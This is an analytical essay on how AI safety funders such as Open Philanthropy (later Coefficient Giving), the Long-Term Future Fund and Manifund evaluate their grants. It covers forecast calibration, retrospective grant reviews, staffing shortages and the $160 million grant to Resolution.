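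But hits-based funders choose grants because they expect a small amount of money to have a large effect. Open Philanthropy thought $30 million could help shape one of the most important organizations in the world. If the grant had that much influence, it could also have done a great deal of harm. If $30 million was too little to affect OpenAI's progress, it is less clear why OpenAI would have given much weight to the donor's advice.

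Defenders also argue that nobody can influence an AI company from outside. Karnofsky could raise safety concerns at OpenAI's board meetings because he was there, and a critic who refused to deal with the company could not. This is a good argument for seeking access, but a funder can seek access without giving general support to the company's research. California's attorney general, an outsider, got an extra independent director onto OpenAI's board by threatening legal trouble. Philanthropists lack that power, but they can pay for outside tests of AI models, legal advice for whistleblowers, or research that regulators can use.

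The remaining defense is that nobody knows what would have happened without the grant. OpenAI already had rich founders and talented researchers, so critics who blame Open Philanthropy for the race to build AI are claiming far more than they can show. But a funder that dismisses the harm on these grounds can't also take credit for OpenAI's safety work, since nobody knows what OpenAI would have done about safety otherwise.

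A funder can prepare for a bad outcome despite the uncertainty. Before supporting an AI developer, it could ask an opponent of the grant to write the strongest case that the grant will speed up dangerous work, and publish that case beside its own. It could also announce which developments would lead it to publicly withdraw its support. For OpenAI, the creation of a for-profit company would have been an obvious one to list, since Karnofsky was reportedly unhappy about the idea 18 months before it happened.

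## Can a funder find out whether its AI grants worked?

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the 2017 OpenAI grant, but a funder with many other grants can check how well its staff predict what grantees will do. Open Philanthropy did this in 2022, and its study appears to be the fullest public record of how a major AI safety funder's expectations compare with what happened.

### What the staff predicted

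Prieto (2022) described the procedure in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* An investigator who recommends a grant can add predictions to the write-up, each with a probability and a date. If the grant goes ahead, the predictions go into a database, and usually the same investigator later marks them true or false. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. They had marked 743 of those, 382 as true and 361 as false.

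Staff were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as they had predicted, except mainly when they were most confident. Events they thought more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time. Staff made just eight of these predictions, but if they had been right to feel 95% sure of each, the chance of getting three or more wrong would have been less than 1%. They were probably overconfident, though eight predictions are too few to tell by how much.

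Prieto summarized accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The score is the average squared gap between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a grantmaker gives a laboratory a 70% chance of publishing a paper, a 20% chance of hiring a new director and a 90% chance of releasing its code. The laboratory publishes the paper but does neither of the other two. The squared gaps are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.81, and their average is 0.31. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The grantmaker was on the right side of 50% for two of the three predictions but still did worse, because the confident mistake about the code added so much to the average.

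Open Philanthropy's average score was 0.217, slightly better than 0.25. The median was 0.160, the score for giving a 60% chance to the outcome that happens.

This was mainly due to low resolution, meaning that staff were not very good at separating the events that would happen from the ones that wouldn't. When about half of all events happen, as they did here, resolution can range from 0 to 0.25, and Open Philanthropy's was 0.037. The Brier score is roughly 0.25 minus resolution, plus a penalty for poor calibration. With perfect calibration, Open Philanthropy's score would have been about 0.213, and poor calibration added only about 0.004.

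A forecaster who sorted events into two equal groups would get the same resolution if 69% of the events in one group happened and 31% in the other. That much resolution is useful, but it is modest for a funder whose method depends on its staff's judgment.

There are good reasons not to judge the staff too harshly. They made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21, and they could revise their forecasts as news came in. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.150, but on very different questions. Investigators may also be much better at telling a promising proposal from a hopeless one, but the study could not have detected this because Open Philanthropy stored predictions only for grants it had approved.

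### What the scores leave out

Prieto acknowledged weaknesses in the study. Investigators usually scored their own predictions, so they could have given themselves the benefit of the doubt when a result was ambiguous, perhaps without noticing. They also chose what to predict and may have preferred easy questions. Of the predictions that had come due, 45% had not been judged true or false. Staff had looked at 115 of these without reaching a verdict and had not yet scored the other 487, often because they were waiting for the grantee to come up for renewal. Nobody knows whether the missing results would raise or lower the average.

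The predictions also concern outcomes well short of the grants' goals. Prieto's examples include whether a grantee will hire analysts, open offices in two more European countries or help to win new cage-free pledges. Two of them depend on opinion. One investigator gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, and another gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work was "very good." Both predictions could come true even if the funder and its expert were mistaken about the work.

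About half of the predictions had time horizons of two years or less, and only 13% had horizons of four years or more. The longer-range predictions were about as accurate as the rest, but Prieto suspected that staff had avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard.

The Brier score is also a poor test of the estimates that matter most in hits-based giving. Suppose each grant has a 1% chance of becoming a hit. A grantmaker who always says 1% will score 0.0099 on average, and one who always says 5% will score 0.0115, which is less than 0.002 worse despite overrating every grant fivefold. Open Philanthropy grouped its forecasts in steps of ten percentage points, which is also too coarse to separate 1% from 5%. In the lowest group, staff gave events an average chance of 6%, and 12% of them happened. This suggests that staff do not generally overrate unlikely events, but it is not evidence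 about hits.

Prieto's account gives no separate accuracy figure for forecasts about AI grants. Three-quarters of the funder's cause areas scored better than 0.25, the score for saying 50% every time, but AI may not be one of them. Publishing some individual forecasts might embarrass a grantee or reveal a political plan, but Coefficient Giving could publish one average score for all its AI grant forecasts without exposing anyone.

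Coefficient Giving does not seem to have published any accuracy figures newer than those in Prieto's 2022 study. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, a short page on the forecasting its staff began in 2016, referred readers to that study. Coefficient Giving closed its separate fund for forecasting projects in March 2026, though it still pays for some through other funds. It reports that its own grantmakers often make predictions about their grants, and its AI staff have made hundreds of grants since Prieto's data ended, so there should now be far more forecasts to score.

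GiveWell has shown that a funder can open its grant forecasts to outside scrutiny. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) explains that GiveWell's researchers put forecasts on each grant's public page, and that GiveWell invited outsiders to make competing forecasts on Metaculus, with $2,250 in prizes for useful comments. GiveWell had results for 198 of the 660 grant forecasts it made from 2021 to 2023, and they showed mild overconfidence. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened.

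Even GiveWell was unable to score one of its forecasts on time. It had given a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would estimate a program of water-treatment dispensers to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. When April came, researchers did not yet have enough new data to update the estimate. GiveWell concluded that it and its grantees often underestimated how long things take.

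Forecasts about whether AI turns out well are much harder to check. For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for evidence about predictions made ten or more years ahead and, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reported finding little he could learn from. Most of the forecasts lacked probabilities, and many were too vague to check. In a 1964 forecast, automation was expected to have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and people could still disagree about whether that happened. A 1972 forecast gave a figure for carbon dioxide in the air in 2000, which anyone can look up. A grantmaker's prediction that a project will strengthen the field of AI safety is vague in the same way as the 1964 forecast.

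### Going back to old grants

A reviewer can look up what became of the grantees instead of scoring predictions. Sempere (2021) did this in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* for the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, after every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He searched for each grantee on Google and two community forums and compared what he found with what the fund had hoped for. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and judged the other 23.

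| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. The success rate is 48% if all six unclear grants failed and 74% if they all succeeded. The unclear grants also received more money than any other group. Sempere at first took finding nothing online as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grantees, he learned that they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

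Sempere's two public examples show what he counted as success. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant and 107,000 afterward, so Sempere judged the grant more successful than expected. He added that its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, which he could not measure. A community center in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism received $50,000. Its organizer said the money kept the center going until it became self-supporting in 2020. Sempere thought the case for its impact was about the same as three years earlier, and judged the grant as successful as expected.

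These are reasonable judgments of whether grantees did what they said they would do, but they don't measure how much good the work did. Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%, which he found a little disappointing, though he suggested it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. It might, but a hits-based funder could say the same of 10% or 60%, because the right rate depends on how valuable the successes were.

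Sempere found that grantees who already had experience in the work they proposed did significantly better, a finding that funders could use. The review covered so few grants that this is only weak evidence, and a fund that applied it too strictly would turn away newcomers like the students who started MATS. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done such a review.

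He shared his full notes with some of the fund's managers but did not publish them, because a mistaken public verdict could badly hurt someone who had taken a risk in good faith. Later grants pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the fund paid out 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, and that 52 grantees asked it not to report on them publicly.

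One grant from that period became a well-known example of failure. In July 2022 the fund approved $100,000 for a small company, Lone Pine Games, to make and market a video game about the "stop button problem," the idea that an AI pursuing a goal may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Almost two years later, a critic who went through the fund's public database could find no sign of the game. The critic also claimed to have found many worse cases, but did not list them.

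The grant's main evaluator replied that it looked bad in retrospect and that he probably wouldn't make it again. He explained that the fund had approved it when money was unusually plentiful and good projects were hard to find, and that most early projects of this kind fail. Another manager said that grantees send progress reports every six months and that he believed this one had worked the promised hours. The fund could therefore check effort, but donors learned that there was no game only because an outsider looked into it.

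The managers then disagreed about whether a finished game would have been worth anything. Universal Paperclips, a game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, had attracted over 450,000 players in 11 days. One manager knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it and took this as evidence against funding games. The evaluator knew several people who had discovered ideas about AI safety through it and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. If two people at the same fund can disagree this much about a famous, finished game, an outside reviewer will struggle to value a little-read research paper.

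The critic chose this grant partly because it went to a company rather than a private individual, so a random sample would have been fairer. Another participant suggested spending 2% of a fund's money on outside evaluators, and labeling long shots in advance so that nobody could call an ordinary failure a long shot afterward. The fund paid out $12.2 million in those 16 months, so 2% would be about $243,000, or roughly $740 a grant, which might pay for a day's work on each. The fund's managers agreed that they should publish more reviews, but they were unhappy with the ones they had already commissioned.

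Grants are also harder to judge when grantees change their plans. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* includes a report from a team that developed a faster statistical method for complex clinical trials and showed it to American and European drug regulators. The team switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out. Reviewers might call that grant a disappointment if they judged it against the original plan, or a lucky hit if they wanted more AI safety researchers.

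### Manifund's hits

More recent reviews come from Manifund, which assessed its own regranting program. In 2026 it appealed to hits-based giving, telling donors that a handful of successes could show the program was worth funding.

If one grant did more good than the whole program cost, and no other grant did serious harm, the program was worthwhile even if every other grant failed. A donor would not need to know whether the others succeeded, but would need a believable estimate of the one success's value.

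Manifund's main example is Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside AI models during training. Four Manifund regrantors gave it $143,000 in 2023, its first research funding. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, the new organization that received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it were a startup. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023. Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised. If the $143,000 had grown 53-fold, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the program had spent in total.

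Manifund acknowledges that the 20% is a guess. At 10%, the grant would be worth $3.8 million, which would no longer cover the program's cost, and at 50% it would be worth $19 million.

The figure is also too high because an early investor's share of a company shrinks whenever the company sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of the next three years, its 2023 backers would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, of their original share, which would reduce the $7.6 million to $3.9 million.

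Richardson, a Manifund staff member, had already raised a more serious doubt in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025), writing that Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, and that Manifund had helped it start several months sooner and with more security. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, gave Manifund more credit, saying he was "pretty sure" that the early support had played a significant role in winning later grants. If there was a 10% chance that Timaeus would never have started without Manifund, a tenth of its $7.6 million would be $760,000, about five times what the regrantors gave. That would still make it an excellent grant, but it would cover only about 15% of the program's cost. The months saved would also be worth something, perhaps a lot if advanced AI is close, but the 53-fold figure does not measure them.

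The most serious problem is that Manifund counts money raised as if it were good done. A startup's investors can sell their shares, but Resolution will spend Coefficient Giving's $160 million. If Resolution achieves nothing, that grant will be one of the largest failures in the history of AI safety funding, and Manifund's calculation will still show a 53-fold return. The grant does show that another safety funder, after watching Timaeus for several years, thought highly of its people. That is real evidence, since Coefficient Giving had reasons to be careful with so much money, but it is a prediction about Resolution by a funder that shares many of Manifund's beliefs about AI.

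A donor could learn more about what Timaeus has achieved from its research. Richardson reported that it had published numerous papers and given talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. He believed it had confirmed its central idea that models go through distinct and important phases as they train. But he warned that he was not well placed to judge the research, and called his review a set of low-confidence opinions. A panel of researchers from outside AI safety could judge whether the results are sound and new, but it is still unknown whether they will make a dangerous system safer.

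Some of Manifund's other successes are more persuasive because people who are not safety funders use the results. A $190,000 grant paid consultants to help write about 3,600 questions on dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons. Researchers now use the questions as a standard test of methods for making AI models forget such knowledge. Regrantors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, and people at DeepMind and Anthropic use its tools for examining the inside of AI models. A $7,200 grant let Rob Long spend five weeks on AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs, and the organization he later founded ran welfare evaluations of an Anthropic model. These examples support the idea that small, early grants can matter, but they don't add up to a value that a donor could compare with $5.2 million.

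The six successes that Manifund describes received about $740,000 in total, or 14% of the program's spending. Manifund publishes a dashboard of every regrant. It asked Claude to rank them all, then chose the six from Claude's top eight. A ranking is a quick way to find the best grants in a long list, but a donor can't learn from it how many of the others achieved anything, or whether any did harm.

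It also can't show whether the regrantors chose well. The program has made 331 grants. If 2% of small AI safety projects would become impressive successes no matter who picked them, Manifund should have about seven by luck. The field has also grown very quickly. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so almost any project that started in 2023 and survived had a good chance of raising much more money. A fair test would compare the projects that regrantors funded in 2023 with similar ones they turned down.

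Richardson's treatment of a much smaller grant is a better model. Two regrantors gave $9,000 toward the 2024 edition of a survey of AI safety research. The survey was published, but it got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition, and its creators never produced a planned version for policymakers. Richardson would still have made the grant, though one of the regrantors was less enthusiastic about it. A donor would learn far more about the program from 50 such accounts of randomly chosen grants than from accounts of its six best.

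### Prison-years and bed nets

Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's early grants were now old enough to show material signs of impact. In global health, these signs include an estimate of lives saved, which Coefficient Giving put at over 100,000 in its next annual letter. The letter's account of AI safety included no such estimate. Sempere's other review shows that this difference matters to critics as well as to the funder.

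*A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* examined about $200 million in grants from 2013 to 2021. To compare them with Open Philanthropy's global health giving, Sempere estimated their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health. His model multiplies the number of prisoners by the share that reform would free, the value of a year out of prison, how many years sooner the money brings reform, the chance of success and the funder's share of the credit.

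For example, suppose the money brings forward by 20 years a reform that frees half of two million prisoners, and each year out of prison is worth one QALY. The gain is 20 million QALYs. With a 3% chance of success and three-quarters of the credit, the expected gain is 450,000 QALYs. If the campaign costs $6 billion, each QALY costs about $13,000.

Sempere used wide ranges instead of single values and estimated a cost between $1,300 and $290,000. The same kind of estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation's bed nets was $90 to $800. Both estimates are very uncertain, but their ranges don't overlap, so he could still say which was better.

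His first version also gave an average of $76,000 per QALY for criminal justice reform. Within a week, readers had spotted that he was averaging the possible costs per QALY instead of dividing the expected cost by the expected number of QALYs. Suppose a $1 million program is equally likely to produce 100 QALYs or one. The cost per QALY is either $10,000 or $1 million, which averages to $505,000. But a funder who paid for many such programs would get an average of 50.5 QALYs from each, at about $20,000 per QALY. Sempere's correction reduced his $76,000 figure to $8,160, still about 33 times his figure for bed nets. For one of the most promising projects, closing the Rikers Island jail in New York, the corrected figure was $837, not far from the $690 he estimated for GiveDirectly's cash transfers.

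Most of the numbers in the model are guesses, including the chance of success, which Sempere put between 1% and 10%. He also left out important effects, such as the money saved on prisons and any change in crime. Other critics thought QALYs were the wrong test for an attempt to build a political movement. So criminal justice reform is measurable only in a limited sense. But prison populations are recorded, a year in prison means the same thing to both sides, and readers could find a ninefold error and get it fixed.

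Where Open Philanthropy could calculate a grant's benefits, it valued a year of prison averted at $50,000 and wanted at least a hundredfold return, so it would pay up to $500 per year averted. A $1 million grant therefore had to avert at least 2,000 years in prison, and more once staff allowed for the chance of failure and for other people's share of the credit.

Open Philanthropy wrote in mid-2019 that GiveWell's top charities were getting harder to beat, but it did not spin out the criminal justice program until late 2021. Sempere calculated that about half of the program's $200 million came after the 2019 post, which he found suspicious. Open Philanthropy replied that its website records the full amount of a multi-year grant in the year it begins. It added that the program's budget had stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 until the spinout, which came with a further $50 million.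 Sempere accepted the accounting but still wondered why so many of the 2019 grants covered several years.

Open Philanthropy had left slowly on purpose. Some grantees had turned down larger grants for fear that it would change its priorities and force them to lay people off, and it thought good program officers would not join if they might suddenly lose their jobs. It accepted that a slow exit meant some spending below its usual standard. It also disagreed with Sempere's guess that it had learned little. Staff said they had learned a lot about funding policy work and had begun giving more weight to the quality of an organization's leader. When Open Philanthropy opened two later programs, it announced that it expected to stay for at least five years.

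The spinout was only partly a judgment on results. Open Philanthropy's *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* also presented it as a natural next step for a program that already advised other donors. But staff could compare the program with bed nets, and the comparison counted against it. An AI grantmaker could copy the rule for prison-years by setting a price for each microdoom (a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe) averted. The grantmaker would then have to guess how many microdooms a grant had averted, and readers like those who corrected Sempere would have no records to check the guess against.

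## How much checking comes before a grant?

When nobody can measure what a grant achieved, careful review of the proposal beforehand matters more. Coefficient Giving's staff have described their investigations several times over the past decade and have been open about how few people there are to carry them out.

### From proposal to approval

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out five stages, though some teams skip the first. An investigator finds a possible grantee, has an initial conversation and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. If that colleague thinks it is worth pursuing, the investigator looks into it for one to three months, or four to six for a complex or multi-year grant. This takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. The investigator then sends a longer write-up to a manager and senior leadership, who often decide within two weeks.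 Next, the outside foundation or charity that will pay the grant does its legal checks. After payment, the investigator usually asks for an update about every six months, but most grantees don't have to send formal written reports.

Over 99.5% of the grants that reach Coefficient Giving's legal checks receive their money, so those checks are not a second opinion on whether a grant is a good idea. Any real chance of rejection comes earlier, while the investigator and a few colleagues are discussing it. Coefficient Giving does not publish how often those colleagues say no.

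*Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine 2019) adapts Open Philanthropy's guidance to its program officers. Officers were to ask who the grant was betting on, what need it would fill, why no other funder was paying, and whether the grantee would do the project anyway with money it already had. Some added a rough estimate of cost-effectiveness. Open Philanthropy also encouraged forecasts, though it no longer published them. Investigators also imagined a smart friend who expected the grant to have no impact, then wrote down what the friend would say and why it did not persuade them.

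This is a good habit, but the imagined friend worries only that the money will be wasted, while critics of the 2017 OpenAI grant worried that it would do harm. Investigators were supposed to consider harm too. *Our Grantmaking So Far*, which Toner wrote before she joined OpenAI's board, included risks and downsides among the questions to answer early on. In both accounts, though, the person who wants to make the grant also presents the objections to it. Toner mentioned that another staff member sometimes questioned the case intensively, but the grant could go ahead without that person's formal approval.

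Investigators also have to judge people. *What's wrong with grantmaking* lists questions about an applicant's competence, their references, and how strongly former colleagues endorse them.

How thorough this checking is varies by grant and depends largely on trust. Toner wrote that the more Open Philanthropy trusted an investigator, the less investigation it generally needed, and she hoped that senior staff would eventually only spot-check a claim or two. Larger grants got more attention. Some senior staff can still make discretionary grants without the standard approval. Staff did not have to answer all of Levine's questions for every grant.

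### Too few grantmakers

Until October 2023, Ajeya Cotra was the only Open Philanthropy employee working mainly on technical AI safety grants. She had recommended about $25 million in grants that year. She had not had time to open an application form, get to know academics who might work on safety, or go back and evaluate large grants. Peter Favaloro, who set up a new team to work alongside her, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back technical grants for a year or two. But when staff tried to find out what they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. More grantmakers would have helped, but they might have had to create many of the opportunities themselves.

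By November 2025 the technical team had three grant investigators. Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, wrote that the team's staff and grants had both roughly tripled in a year, and that the team thought its impact per dollar had stayed about the same. The team was judging its own grants, most of which were less than a year old.

Coefficient Giving later reported that the team made more than 200 grants in 2025, totaling $157 million. That is about $52 million and 67 grants for each of three investigators. At 230 working days a year, each would have about three and a half days per grant, and Mendel spent most of his time trying to attract better proposals. This is a crude average, because other staff share some of the work, the size of the team changed during the year, and a renewal needs less attention than a new organization. Still, a typical investigation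 takes one to three months, and most of that time must go to waiting and working on other grants.

The situation is similar across the field. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates how many people each funder employed on AI safety in mid-2026. The last column shows each funder's expected giving for the year divided by that number.

| Funder | AI safety staff | Expected 2026 giving per staff member |
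|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 2 | $125 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | 13 | $27 million |
| Coefficient Giving | 70 | $14 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 8 | $13 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 2 | $10 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 8 | $4 million |

Not all of these people investigate grants, so the amount per grantmaker is higher. One former Coefficient Giving grantmaker guessed in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work full-time. If they direct the roughly $1.8 billion that the main funders expect to give this year, that averages $30 million to $60 million each. In May, Coefficient Giving told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

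Hiring is slow because the people best able to judge research usually want to do research. When Mendel got his offer, he learned that no other candidate was left. He expected the team to lower its hiring standard only slightly, because it feared long-term damage. Trainees provide some help. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a placement in which fellows help lead grant investigations under a mentor.

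The shortage also affects who gets considered. FAR.AI, a research organization, received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on to other researchers. It says on its *Grantmaking* page that it can evaluate only a limited number of proposals, so it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. This is an understandable way to save time, but researchers without the right contacts cannot apply.

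More staff would not necessarily bring better judgment. A critic who had held three calls with Coefficient Giving replied to Mendel that most of its grantmakers lacked a detailed understanding of the hardest parts of alignment. The critic suspected that they had trouble acquiring it because most people who talked to them wanted money. Coefficient Giving has also lost some expertise. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Karnofsky had wanted his staff to know the ten best counterarguments to their views on AI and the replies to each, and that leadership's demand for such research shrank somewhat after he left. She and two other long-serving AI strategy researchers left in 2025, and Berger has called rebuilding a research team a potential priority. Without such a team, staff may check each grant competently and still miss a mistaken assumption that many grants share.

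Someone who had recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that staff time should be such an obstacle. The fund temporarily hires people who, within a month or two, direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The commenter argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't. The leader of one of Coefficient Giving's teams replied that some of those groups were in Coefficient Giving's queue, while others could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard. The team leader also had specific information that made them pessimistic about some groups the fund had supported. If that information is accurate, it is a good argument for careful investigation, because people relying on common sense and a few weeks' work had missed it.

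### Faster decisions

Coefficient Giving has responded to the shortage partly by shortening its investigations and cutting steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above its standard. It announced these changes in September 2026. In one example it gave, staff approved an initial $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. The grant was to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

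The organization also closed its open call for AI governance proposals to free staff for "active grantmaking," in which they identify a gap, design a project to fill it and recruit a founder. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, this takes much more staff time than reviewing applications and renewals. The former grantmaker who estimated the size of the profession regularly saw plausible proposals wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

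Active grantmaking can make a project more ambitious. Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 to pay for computing. Mendel encouraged him to consider a larger project, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant for Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, the founders of Theorem. The company works on mathematically proving that software behaves as intended. It later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its group at Y Combinator, a startup accelerator. Gross and Agrawal think they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

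But a grantmaker who helped to design a project is badly placed to find its flaws. Finding them then depends more on the one other person who must approve a typical grant, and that person will know the project mainly through the investigator's write-up. The former grantmaker said a big part of the job was advocating for good proposals to senior people who lack the time to investigate for themselves. Such an approver can catch a weak argument but will have trouble noticing a fact that the investigator left out.

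Project Tailwind, the call for founders that Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, takes the active approach further. It also uses talent scouts and offers a bounty for successful referrals, according to *About Project Tailwind*. The project's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists amounts of $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organization, and $20 million to $200 million or more to operate at scale. Promising candidates submit a proposal and then have a short pitch meeting, after which staff aim to decide quickly. Especially strong candidates can go straight to the meeting. Software discards submissions that are off-topic or appear to be AI-generated, and staff don't promise to answer the rest.

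A short meeting is a reasonable basis for a $200,000 planning grant, because the founder's work will then provide much better evidence for the next decision. Founders can apply for the next level after as little as three months, which is long enough to see whether they can recruit a team but probably not whether their idea reduces any risk. New organizations with exceptional founders can also apply for the largest grants without first receiving a smaller one. Staff may well investigate those cases for longer, but the published process is the same for every grant size. The bounty gives people a reason to praise the founders they refer, so staff should trust those recommendations less than ordinary references.

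### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Resolution began in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, leads it, and its other founders come from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus. It announced the grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, although complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months. Staff could draw on Irving's long public record and on funders' years of watching Timaeus, but these people had never run a large organization together.

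Resolution had already published a detailed plan, in which it argued that AI companies' safety work is mostly reactive and produces methods that work, though nobody knows when they will fail. Resolution wants principled reasons to believe that if a model behaves well in training, it will also behave well in situations nobody can test in advance. It plans to pursue several kinds of theory and experiment at once and have AI do much of the work. As evidence that AI had become capable of this, the founders cited an AI system's disproof of a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

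They also wrote that all of the bets could fail, and that they knew of no single approach that was highly likely to succeed. They were not confident that automated research would work in time, and they warned that Resolution might make it harder for others to start new groups by hiring experienced researchers. This is a good public case for a long shot because it explains specifically why the work could matter and where it might go wrong.

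But the grantee wrote that case. Coefficient Giving has publicly explained the grant by saying that it wants to bet big from the start where it has high conviction, and that Irving's organization will expand rigorous alignment research. It has not published its forecasts, the best argument against the grant, or its reasons for choosing $160 million, which is more than the $100 million to $150 million Resolution originally aimed to raise.

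Holding back a third of the money protects Coefficient Giving if Resolution can't recruit or turns out to need less computing power. It offers little protection against the research failing, because the published conditions concern growth. Suppose Resolution has an 80% chance of meeting them and, independently, a 20% chance of a major research success. There is then a 64% chance that Coefficient Giving will pay the full amount and get no such success. That may still be a good bet, but the conditions would do nothing to stop it from turning out badly. (The private grant agreement may include research milestones as well.)

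Outsiders will be able to check some of Resolution's progress. It aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to publish openly by default. It wants to prove that certain training methods would make unsafe behavior tolerably rare, given stated assumptions. Other researchers can check such a proof, which makes this grant easier to evaluate than most grants for conceptual work. It is harder to judge whether the assumptions are close enough to how companies train AI, and the founders acknowledge that the assumptions may not strictly hold.

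Resolution also counts finding obstacles to alignment as a success. It should, because learning that a popular safety method cannot work could save years of wasted effort. But someone could later describe a lack of progress as evidence that the problem is hard. Coefficient Giving could guard against this by asking outside researchers whether Resolution had demonstrated a specific obstacle or had just got stuck. In 2017 Open Philanthropy published three questions for judging its OpenAI grant later, but it announced none for the Resolution grant, which is more than five times as large.

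### Missing proof and missing reasons

A dispute over Open Philanthropy's grant to Helena, an organization outside AI research, raised the question of how much a funder can excuse by appealing to hits-based giving. An outsider who examined the grant could not see why Open Philanthropy had made it. The complaints included Helena's lack of relevant expertise and an allegation of misrepresentation. A defender replied that Open Philanthropy openly practices hits-based giving.

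Another participant, who accepted hits-based giving, thought this answered only the complaint about expertise. In this participant's view, a lack of experience should not rule out a project that otherwise looks promising, but a funder still needs specific reasons to think it could be a hit. The participant took the main criticism to be that the only visible reason in Helena's case was its field, where other projects also worked. The defender conceded that the appeal to hits did not address the strongest argument against the grant, but still thought it answered the complaint about expertise.

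This distinction seems right. Suppose that 2% of projects in an important field become hits. The field's importance makes every hit more valuable, but it can't show that one applicant has a 10% chance when the others have 2%. To conclude that, the funder needs a reason specific to the applicant, such as an unusual plan, a rare skill or access to someone powerful. The reason can be speculative and unproven. Resolution's plan offers several such reasons, but the critics could not find one in Helena's case.

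But they were judging only the published case. Open Philanthropy may have had a good unpublished reason, and the outsider who began the dispute mainly argued that more detail could have cleared up some of the concerns. AI safety grants raise the same problem. Open Philanthropy's public write-up of its $10.7 million grant to Redwood Research in 2022 gave the amount, the 18-month term and a brief description of Redwood, but no explanation of why the grant was worth making. Staff may have spent months on it. Since 2017, Open Philanthropy had written in detail only about selected grants, so a short page is not evidence of either a short investigation or a careful one.

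Cotra gave 80,000 Hours another reason for this reticence. Since AI policy became so contentious, opponents have looked for material to use against Open Philanthropy, and if they seriously damaged it, many of its grantees would struggle to find other money. Open Philanthropy had once planned to publish the grants it turned down, with explanations, and it wrote publicly about the strengths and weaknesses of its first program officers, but it gave up on these ambitions before AI policy became so contentious. The risk of attack is a strong reason to keep frank doubts about a grantee private, but a much weaker reason to leave out the main argument for a grant, which the grantee would usually be happy to see in print.

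### Speed against scrutiny

Coefficient Giving's best argument for moving quickly is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Suppose a safety grant funds useful work at a steady rate until then. If transformative AI arrives in three years, a month's delay loses one thirty-sixth of the work, or about 3%, which is worth about $4.4 million on a $160 million grant. If it arrives in ten years, the loss is less than 1%, or about $1.3 million.

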